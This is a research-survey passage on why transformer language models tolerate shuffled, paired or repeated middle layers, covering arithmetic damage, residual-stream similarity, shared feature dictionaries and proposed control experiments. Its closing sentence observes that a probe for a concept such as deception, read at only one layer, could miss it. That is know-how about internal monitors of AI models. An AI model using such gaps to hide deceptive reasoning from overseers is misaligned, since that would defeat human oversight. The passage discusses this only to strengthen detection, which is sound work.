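Averaged parallel shrinks every update, so it is partly a removal test. The mistakes in the clothing example could come from weakened updates rather than from the change in order. Reversal and the Ladder conversion are better evidence that order matters, because both add every update in full and GSM8K scores still fell steeply.

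Retraining results also suggest that layers can learn to calculate from incomplete inputs more easily than a model can make up for missing layers. Shrestha and colleagues removed layers from a Llama 3.1 8B model and fine-tuned it on the original model's answers to GSM8K training problems. Its score rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, still far below the original 79.3%. The Ladder version of the same model recovered completely after retraining. The two teams used different amounts and kinds of training data, so the comparison is rough.

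### An experiment to separate the explanations

No published test appears to have measured one-token arithmetic in a model with paired or reordered layers. Doing so would be a small extension of Shrestha and colleagues' test. An experimenter could pair the middle layers of an open model, run about a thousand single-digit problems, each in one forward pass, and check the probability of each digit.

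The table gives the result that each explanation predicts, if it were the only cause.

| Test with layers paired | Calculation needs steps in order | Long answers compound errors | Strict scoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-digit sums, best of the ten digits | large drop | small drop | small drop |
| One-digit sums, best of all tokens | large drop | small drop | large drop |
| Long free answers without calculation | small drop | large drop | large drop |

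Word problems need one more test, in which the experimenter supplies a correct solution up to each result and checks whether the model gets the next number right. This keeps earlier mistakes from affecting later ones. If the paired model gets 90% of these results right and a typical problem has four, we would expect it to solve about 66% of the problems from compounding errors alone. A much lower score on complete answers would suggest damage elsewhere, such as in planning the solution.

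A large drop on one-digit sums would still not prove that order is the cause, because arithmetic may be sensitive to any disturbance. Two controls would help:

- Add random noise to the residual stream, with the same size as the change that pairing makes. If arithmetic suffers just as much, it is fragile in general, and the missing links between layers are not special.
- Move the pairs along by one, so that layers 16 and 17 run together instead of 15 and 16. This drops different links but leaves the number of pairs the same. If accuracy changes sharply, particular links between neighbours matter.

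It would also help to vary the number of operations. If the model computes 7 + 5 in one layer and subtracts 6 in a later one, pairing layers should hurt two-step sums more than one-step sums, even after allowing for their greater difficulty. The model's steps may differ from those of a person working on paper. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add four numbers and found that they learned the highest digit first and the units last, even when they had to write the units first. This finding concerns the order of learning rather than the order of computation across layers, but it is a reason not to assume that a model computes carries from right to left.

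### Does harder reasoning use more layers?

If arithmetic needs its steps in order, we might expect harder problems to use more of the model's layers. Csordás and colleagues looked for this in Llama 3.1 and didn't find it. They scored each layer by how much skipping it changed later layers' updates and the output at future tokens, then averaged the layer numbers, weighted by these scores. This average, the *depth score*, rises when late layers matter more. It stayed flat across the five difficulty levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, and across questions that required chaining different numbers of facts.

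In another test, they replaced the stream at one token with an uninformative average, one layer at a time, to see how long the model needed that token. In an arithmetic example, all the input tokens mattered until about the middle of the stack. Numbers used in later steps didn't stay important for more layers than the others, though they should have if the model carried out the steps in successive layers. From this and the earlier finding that layers in the second half build little on one another, they concluded that the second half mostly refines the prediction for the current token.

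Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended this work to Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They define "effective depth" as the point where a model stops composing new features and starts refining its prediction, not as the number of sequential steps. In the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B, this point was at layer 43 for HellaSwag and layer 46 for both GSM8K and a high-school maths contest, by one measure. Models trained to write long chains of reasoning didn't use more layers per token. Hu and colleagues attribute these models' better reasoning to the longer text, which spreads the work over many passes.

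Their measures are unstable, as they acknowledge. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, a measure based on early predictions put the point at layer 1 for GSM8K and at layers 20 and 24 for the other two tasks. Averaging over all the tokens in an answer may also hide a real effect, because many of them are easy connecting words.

In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) avoided this by using questions with one-token answers. Each story gives a chain of 2 to 10 family relations, and the model must name the relation between two people. The researchers got a prediction after every layer by applying the model's final output step early. In some larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier on short chains than on long ones. Most smaller models did poorly on the task and showed no such difference.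 This evidence is limited, but it comes from a cleaner test of serial reasoning within one pass.

Arithmetic can depend on layer order even if the depth score is the same for easy and hard problems. Suppose that every multiplication uses the same five layers, each of which needs the output of the one before. Easy and hard problems would then have the same depth score, and reversing those layers would ruin both. Csordás and colleagues found that the number of steps doesn't grow with difficulty, which still allows for a fixed sequence of steps.

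Their findings about the second half of the stack are harder to reconcile with the GSM8K results. The Ladder conversion changed only the upper 16 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Calvo González and colleagues paired 12 layers of Qwen3 4B, also in the upper half, and the reported averages imply that the GSM8K score fell by roughly 50 points. If layers in the upper half build little on one another, neither change should have done so much harm.

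One possible reason is that Ladder also keeps each layer's feed-forward sublayer from receiving that layer's attention output. Skipping whole layers doesn't test this link. Pairing mostly keeps the link, so its loss can't be the whole explanation. Csordás and colleagues also measured how much updates change, and a small change may be enough to turn a 4 into a 5. Such errors would then compound and make the final score much worse. The one-token test would show how much of the drop comes from the initial errors and how much from compounding.

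The depth findings may also not apply to models trained mainly on maths. Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on maths problems, and these models used more layers for later steps of a calculation. Fine-tuning Llama on the same kind of problems mostly didn't have this effect. A specialist maths model could therefore be more sensitive to layer order than a general model of the same size.

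### What to test before using a rearranged model

Reading a few answers for fluency will miss the problem, since the parallel version's clothing answer looks perfectly sensible until someone checks the sums. The following tests are more useful, roughly in order of cost:

1. Run one-token sums on the original and the rearranged model. With 1,000 problems and accuracy near 60%, the margin of error for each model is about 3 points. A clear drop is enough reason to narrow the window before trying anything slower.
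2. Change one pair of layers at a time and repeat the sums. Leave the most damaging pairs in their normal order. Nepal and colleagues found that the layers critical for maths stayed the same after instruction tuning, distillation and reinforcement learning, so a map made on a base model will probably be a good starting point for its variants. Their map comes from removing layers, however, so it can't replace the test of pairs.
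3. Run GSM8K and a coding test with complete written answers. Sort the wrong answers into bad plans, bad calculations and text that repeats or never ends. For code, the error messages do much of this sorting automatically.
4. Run GSM8K again with a calculator. Its model solutions mark each calculation in double angle brackets, so a program can detect the expression and insert the result. In the clothing problem, this would have given 49.50, 67.50 and 126. If the score mostly recovers, the rearranged model may be usable wherever it has a calculator.
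5. Include problems that are longer and harder than the intended use, because the corrections between neighbouring layers that Patrawala and colleagues found are most frequent on numbers and in long texts.

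## Deciding what order tolerance shows about the layers

Rearranging the middle layers can ruin a model's arithmetic but leave much of its commonsense reasoning intact. Researchers explain this tolerance in four ways, and more than one could apply to the same model.

Sun and colleagues think that the middle layers share one representation space, so each layer can use a stream that any of the others has written to. They compare the layers to painters on an assembly line who pass along a canvas. Each painter has a speciality, such as birds or wheels, and either adds a few strokes or passes the canvas on unchanged. Because they all understand paintings in the same way, they can trade places or all paint at once without ruining the picture, although some of the background may end up on top of the foreground. Owen He suggested the analogy after seeing some of the early results, so it didn't predict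 them. Sun and colleagues call it a tool for thinking, not a rigorous theory.

The main rival explanation for order tolerance is general robustness. Each layer's update is small compared with the residual stream, which is the sum of the earlier layers' outputs, so most disturbances in the middle of the stack have little effect, regardless of what the layers have in common.

Zou and colleagues think the lower layers form a pipeline, where each step needs the one before, and the upper layers form an ensemble, whose members contribute more or less independently. Calvo González and colleagues interpret their shuffling results as several layers "working at the same level of abstraction". This interpretation contradicts the common belief that each layer builds complex features out of simpler ones from earlier layers.

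### Similar streams are weak evidence

Sun and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between the streams after different layers. In Llama 2 13B, the 40 layers fell into four or five groups: layer 0, layers 1 to 3, a large middle group, and the last one or two layers. Within the middle group, the streams were similar even after layers that were far apart, and they took this as a sign that the middle layers share a space.

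We should expect high similarity even if the layers have nothing in common. Suppose ten layers each add an update 5% as long as the stream vector, and every update is at right angles to the stream and to all the other updates. The cosine similarity between the stream before and after the ten layers is

1 / √(1 + 10 × 0.05²) ≈ 0.99.

Updates of 20% would still leave a similarity of 0.85.

A fixed part shared by every stream vector raises the similarity further. If each vector is the sum of the same part of length 3 and an unrelated part of length 1 at right angles to it, any two vectors have a similarity of 0.9. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) removed such fixed parts by subtracting each layer's average vector. Neighbouring layers' streams were still fairly similar, and more so in larger models.

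Zou and colleagues found that layer inputs in LLaMA models were more similar in deeper layers and in larger models. They attribute the effect of depth to the growing running sum. This is the general-robustness explanation, so their similarity results don't favour the ensemble explanation over it.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that high similarity only suggests a shared space, and that low similarity would be better evidence against one. They put more weight on the match between the similarity pattern and the layers that Llama 2 7B could lose or swap. Westerhoff and colleagues report a similar match in Qwen3-8B, using next-token predictions after each layer instead of stream vectors. The predictions changed sharply at layer 6, the boundary that repeated blocks couldn't span, and again at layer 25, after which skipping layers was roughly neutral. General robustness would also produce such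 a match, because where updates are large relative to the stream, similarity drops and disturbances do more harm.

Similarity can also be high where a model doesn't tolerate changes. Gong and colleagues found that the middle layers of TabPFN-3, a transformer for tables, form a block of high similarity by two measures, and that the block includes layers far apart. Changing the order of the layers still made predictions worse on average. In Garcia's pruning tests on Qwen3-8B, removing the layer chosen using representation similarity did more damage than removing the layer chosen using the interchange test.

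*Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports a related failure in image models. The experimenters connected the first part of one model to the later layers of another through a trained layer. Even when this layer closely reproduced the second model's features at the junction, the final features could differ.

### What tolerance of shuffling adds

A shuffling test is more demanding than a similarity score because the displaced layers have to compute something useful. General robustness easily explains why skipping a few middle layers does little harm, since it removes only a small part of a large sum. It doesn't as easily explain why running the layers in the wrong order does less harm than skipping them, as Sun and colleagues found. If M displaced layers wrote updates unrelated to their normal ones, the residual stream would lose the right updates and gain wrong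 ones. If all of these updates had length 1 and pointed in unrelated directions, the squared error would be 2M, compared with M for skipping. Since shuffling did less harm, most displaced layers probably write something close to their normal update, or something equally useful.

The small-update argument also explains this once it accounts for the layers' inputs. A layer given nearly the same input produces nearly the same update, wherever it runs. Tolerance of shuffling is therefore good evidence that most middle layers depend only weakly on one another's recent updates. Whether that amounts to a shared space depends on how "shared space" is defined.

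In a weak sense, layers share a space if they read and write in the same coordinates, so that later layers can use an update whichever layer wrote it. Order tolerance supports this, and skip connections nearly guarantee it. In a stronger sense, they share a space if they also use what earlier layers have computed, as a painter might add wheels only after seeing the body of a car. Order tolerance counts somewhat against this, because layers that relied heavily on each other's recent updates would fail when the order changed. The best evidence for the stronger sense is that running the parallel layers in a loop worked better than running them once, but looping may help mainly by restoring the size of the update.

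Calvo González and colleagues' test can't show that layers work at the same "level of abstraction". Perplexity after a shuffle measures how much the layers depend on each other, but not what kind of features they compute. For example, if one layer tracked open brackets and another recalled capital cities, the two could be swapped without changing the output because neither needs the other, yet they wouldn't be working at the same level.

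Zhao and colleagues suggest that BERT extracts low-level features first regardless of which layers run first. This would mean that a layer's job depends on its position. Lad and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-1.4B, where some feed-forward sublayers wrote an update more like their neighbour's when moved one place earlier. But Zhao and colleagues measured only accuracy. A direct test would be to shuffle BERT's layers and check after each one whether a simple classifier can read parts of speech from the residual stream. If the suggestion is right, parts of speech should become readable early in every order.

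Csordás and colleagues found that later layers build little on one another, which supports Zou and colleagues' mixed view. But Llama 3.1 8B got worse at maths after the Ladder conversion, which changed only its upper layers, and this is evidence against that view.

Zou and colleagues also point out that a little fine-tuning nearly restored their parallel models, and suggest that the middle layers may have worked as an ensemble all along. But the Ladder model also recovered its maths performance after brief training, even though its upper layers had clearly depended on one another before. Quick recovery may therefore only show that layers can learn to work without an input they once used.

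Garcia's results on training fit the painters analogy better than they fit a plain ensemble or general robustness. In Pythia models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, the gap between the harm from replacing a layer and the harm from swapping two layers grew over training. The layers became more specialised without their order becoming equally important. The gap was concentrated in layers close together, so the results are weaker evidence about distant ones.

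### What the single-layer repeat leaves open

The collapse under single-layer repeat rules out the simplest explanation of order tolerance, that the middle layers are all near copies of one another. It doesn't show whether the tolerance comes from a shared space or from general robustness, because a model that tolerates every small change could still fail under one this large.

The failure also doesn't rule out that one layer, repeated, could do most of what the separate layers do. Zhao and colleagues took a fine-tuned BERT-base and built 12 new models, each repeating one of its layers 12 times. Without further training, performance dropped to the level of guessing. Three more passes through the training data improved it significantly. The models built from layers 2 to 5 did best, and those built from the higher layers still did badly. Part of the initial failure was therefore a mismatch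 that brief training could repair. The differences between the 12 models are better evidence of specialisation than the initial failure, although they come from one classification task with only three possible answers.

### Which controls researchers have run

Four controls could help distinguish between the explanations. In the table, "general robustness" means the simple version, in which only the size of a disturbance matters.

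| Control | Prediction from general robustness | Prediction from a shared space | Has anyone run it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replace the displaced layers' updates with random vectors of the same length | About as good as shuffling | Much worse than shuffling | Not for shuffling, only for other disturbances |
| Insert layers from a separately trained model | About as good as shuffling | Much worse than shuffling | Apparently not, though researchers have joined parts of two models |
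| Train a model without skip connections | Little tolerance | Little tolerance | Yes, in small image networks |
| Learn one dictionary of features for all layers | None | The same features appear at many layers | Yes, mostly in small language models |

#### Random updates

The experiment closest to the random-update control is by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They rotated the stream vector after an early layer towards a chosen direction while keeping its length fixed, then measured how much the stream changed near the end of the model. Some directions were random, and others represented concepts such as gender or wealth. They found the concept directions by averaging the differences between matched pairs of prompts.

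In Gemma 2 9B, small rotations had little effect in any direction, as expected from general robustness. But at every angle, for at least 63% of the 30 test inputs, rotating towards a concept changed the later stream more than rotating towards a random direction. The effect on the model's predictions varied by a factor of up to about 70 across all the directions tested.

They also rotated the stream towards mixtures of two directions. If only the size of a disturbance mattered, a mixture would be about as disruptive as a pure direction, after allowing for how sensitive the model is to each. This was true of random directions, but mixtures of concepts were less disruptive than the concepts themselves in all six models, which had between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters. Disturbances of equal size can therefore do very different amounts of harm, so the simple version of general robustness, in which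 only size matters, is wrong.

This matters for shuffling because the errors it causes come from the layers' own updates, which probably lie along directions that the model uses. A model's tolerance of random noise therefore probably overestimates its tolerance of a new order. The right control would measure how far a shuffle moves the stream at the end of the window, then move the original stream equally far in a random direction. If the shuffled model does better than the noisy one, its layers are doing something more specific than keeping the stream within a safe distance of the original. Lys and colleagues ran this kind of comparison for looped blocks, and the looped version did better, but nobody appears to have done it for a shuffled window.

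General robustness may come partly from the layers correcting disturbances, not only from a small update making little difference to a large sum. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, argue that the layers move a disturbed stream back towards the kind that real text produces. They took stream vectors from real text in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3-8B, made synthetic vectors with the same average and the same correlations between entries, and ran both kinds through the following layers.

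The real vectors generally got longer with each layer, while the synthetic ones often got shorter. At the best layer in each model, a threshold on this growth separated the two kinds with an AUROC between 0.965 and 0.997, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. As the synthetic vectors passed through more layers, their growth approached that of the real ones. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction spread over many layers. Some of their experiments removed all context except a start marker, so those provide little evidence about errors that attention would spread between tokens.

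Repair by later layers is probably not the main reason a model tolerates a new layer order. If it were, early windows should tolerate shuffling best, because more layers remain to repair the damage. In Llama 2 7B, however, pairing layers did the least harm when the window ended at layer 28 of 32, although early layers may be so fragile that they hide the effect of repair. A simple check would be to apply the growth threshold to the stream that leaves a shuffled window and see whether the vectors look real or synthetic.

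Models also seem to learn robustness. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes gradually moving the residual stream after the first layer from one prompt's vector to another's. In trained models, the output stayed almost constant over a wide region and then changed abruptly. Models with random weights had no such regions, and the boundaries between regions became sharper with more training and larger model size. Sharp boundaries might help explain why accuracy collapses suddenly as more layers run in pairs, but this is a guess.

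#### Layers from another model

*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) describes starting a computation in one language model and finishing it in another from the same family. The two models' residual streams use different coordinates, so the experimenters had to learn a map between them. Layers within a single model need no such map, and this is the strongest form of the claim that they share a space.

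Nobody appears to have inserted a single layer from another model into a frozen model's stack. Without a map between the two models' activation spaces, the layer would probably act like a random update. If a layer translated by such a map did as well as one of the model's own layers moved out of position, order tolerance would show only that the stack can use any competent layer, not that its own layers had learned to work together.

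#### Models without skip connections

Zhao and colleagues showed that removing skip connections from small image networks removes most of their order tolerance. As future work, Sun and colleagues suggest repeating their tests on transformers without skip connections, which perform worse to begin with. This would be useful, but it couldn't distinguish between the two main explanations, because skip connections provide both the common coordinates and the large running sum.

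A better experiment would keep the skip connections and vary the size of the updates relative to the stream. BERT comes close to this because it normalises after each sublayer, and its layers still commute fairly well. This favours common coordinates over the running sum as the explanation, though BERT differs from newer models in other ways.

#### One dictionary of features for all layers

A *sparse autoencoder* learns a large dictionary of directions and describes each stream vector as a sum of a few of them. Many of these directions correspond to recognisable concepts. Researchers usually train a separate dictionary for each layer, which makes it hard to tell whether a direction at layer 10 matches one at layer 12. Lawson and colleagues trained a single dictionary on the stream vectors after every layer, mainly in Pythia models.

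Over 10 million tokens, most dictionary entries were active at several layers. Lawson and colleagues measured how widely each entry's activity was spread over the layers, as a share of the spread for all entries together. The share would be 0% if every entry belonged to a single layer and 100% if every entry were spread as widely as the whole dictionary. The measured share was between 54% and 88%, and was generally higher in larger models. This supports the view that the layers use a common set of features, and so share a space in the weak sense.

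For any single token, however, an entry was usually active at only one layer, and its spread over layers was only about 1% to 10% of its overall spread. The same feature seems to appear at different depths for different tokens. Lawson and colleagues had expected an entry to stay on once it switched on, as the painters' canvas also suggests, since strokes remain visible.

Part of this may come from the method. The autoencoder keeps only the 32 strongest entries for each vector, so a feature can be dropped when later layers write something stronger, even though it is still in the stream. The autoencoder's reconstruction also loses a lot of information. When Lawson and colleagues replaced one layer's stream with its reconstruction in five Pythia models, the prediction error rose by 0.40 to 0.57 nats per token. Shuffling ten layers of Llama 2 7B raised it by only 0.38. Sun and colleagues also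 found Pythia-6.9B less tolerant of reordering than Llama 2 7B, so Pythia isn't the ideal family for finding the features behind that tolerance.

Lawson and colleagues checked whether the coordinates drift with depth by using a *tuned lens*, a learned translation of each layer's stream into the coordinates of the last layer. If drift had hidden shared features, the translation should have spread the entries over more layers. It lowered the share to about 40% over many tokens and raised the spread for single tokens, so there is no clear sign that drift was hiding shared features.

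The same dictionary entry can recur at two layers even if they write different kinds of things, because the stream at layer 20 still contains what layer 10 left there. *ReSAE* (2026) gets around this by using a linear formula to predict each chosen layer's stream from that of the previous chosen layer, then training a dictionary only on the remainder that the formula misses. However, it uses a separate dictionary for each layer. Training one dictionary on the remainders from all the middle layers would be the best available test of Calvo González and colleagues' claim about levels of abstraction. If the layers work at the same level, the same entries should recur in what each layer adds.

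### Recovering the order of a shuffled network

A network that tolerates a new layer order can still contain clear evidence of the old one. *I Dropped a Neural Net* (Park, 2026) solves a puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street, which split a trained network into 97 unlabelled pieces. It was a residual network with 48 blocks, not a language model. Each block had an input matrix and an output matrix, and one more matrix produced the final prediction. To reassemble the network, Park also had 10,000 inputs and the original network's predictions for them. There are about 10¹²² ways to pair the matrices and order the blocks.

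Park first matched each input matrix to its output matrix. The product of two true partners is a square matrix with strongly negative diagonal entries. Park scored every combination by how much the diagonal stood out. True partners scored at least 1.76 and all other combinations at most 0.58, so every match was correct. Park shows that the negative diagonal follows if training keeps each block from stretching or shrinking small input changes on average, assuming that each hidden unit is active half the time.

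Park first sorted the 48 blocks by the overall size of their output matrices. This gave a rough order from the weights alone, because later blocks tend to write larger updates. Park then went through the stack repeatedly, swapping two neighbouring blocks whenever that brought the predictions closer to the original ones. After 72 swaps, the error was zero and the order was correct.

Each swap of neighbours reverses one pair, so the rough guess had at most 72 of the 1,128 pairs in the wrong order, or about 6%. A single number from each block's weights was enough to recover nearly the whole order. Another starting guess, based on the size of each block's update when it reads the raw input, needed 122 swaps even though its initial error was about half as large (0.037 compared with 0.076). How much a wrong order increases the error depends on which pairs are reversed as well as how many.

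Park argues that the blocks nearly commute, for the same reason that small updates in a transformer do, and expected this to make comparisons between blocks unreliable. Hardly any comparisons were unreliable, and the preferred orders contradicted each other (A before B, B before C, but C before A) in only 66 of 17,296 groups of three blocks. Blocks that nearly commute can therefore still have a consistent order.

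Recovering the exact order doesn't show that order matters much, though. Park could compare every candidate with the original network's predictions, and only the right order reproduced them perfectly, so the method would work even if wrong orders changed the predictions only very slightly. It is more informative that the search never got stuck, because this means every wrong order it reached could be improved by swapping two neighbouring layers.

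The network was also much simpler than a language model, with no attention and a stream only 48 numbers wide. To repeat the test on a language model, an experimenter could shuffle 20 middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B and try to restore their order by swapping neighbouring layers when doing so reduces the KL divergence from the original model. The search might get stuck if some layers work only in groups, because improving the order would then require moving several layers at once.

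### What to infer when reading a model's internals

If a window of layers tolerates shuffling, each layer can process the inputs the others usually receive, and most of the layers depend only weakly on one another on the text tested. This justifies comparing the streams at different middle layers directly. The tolerance doesn't show that the layers do the same job, or that no pair of them depends strongly on its order. For example, two layers in a window of ten could carry out a step of arithmetic that requires them to run in order, and shuffling them might hardly affect average perplexity.

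Disturbing a layer may hardly change the output even if the layer matters, because later layers may correct the disturbance, as Finlayson and colleagues propose. Subtracting one layer's update from a later layer's input, as Csordás and colleagues did, tests more directly whether the later layer depends on the earlier one.

Tolerance also doesn't mean that layers are independent modules. *Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (2026) treats a frozen model's layers as parts that a small predictor can skip, keep or repeat for each input. When Westerhoff and colleagues reproduced this work, they found that the predictor's gains came only from repairing the format of the answers, and that one fixed arrangement did better than the predictor. Some arrangements did correct wrong answers, but undoing any one of their changes usually brought the error back. If the layers were independent, the effects of the changes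 should have been more separable.

Lawson and colleagues' results suggest that the same feature can appear at layer 10 for one token and at layer 14 for another. A detector for a concept such as deception could miss the second case if it reads only layer 10, so it is safer to train and test it on several neighbouring layers.
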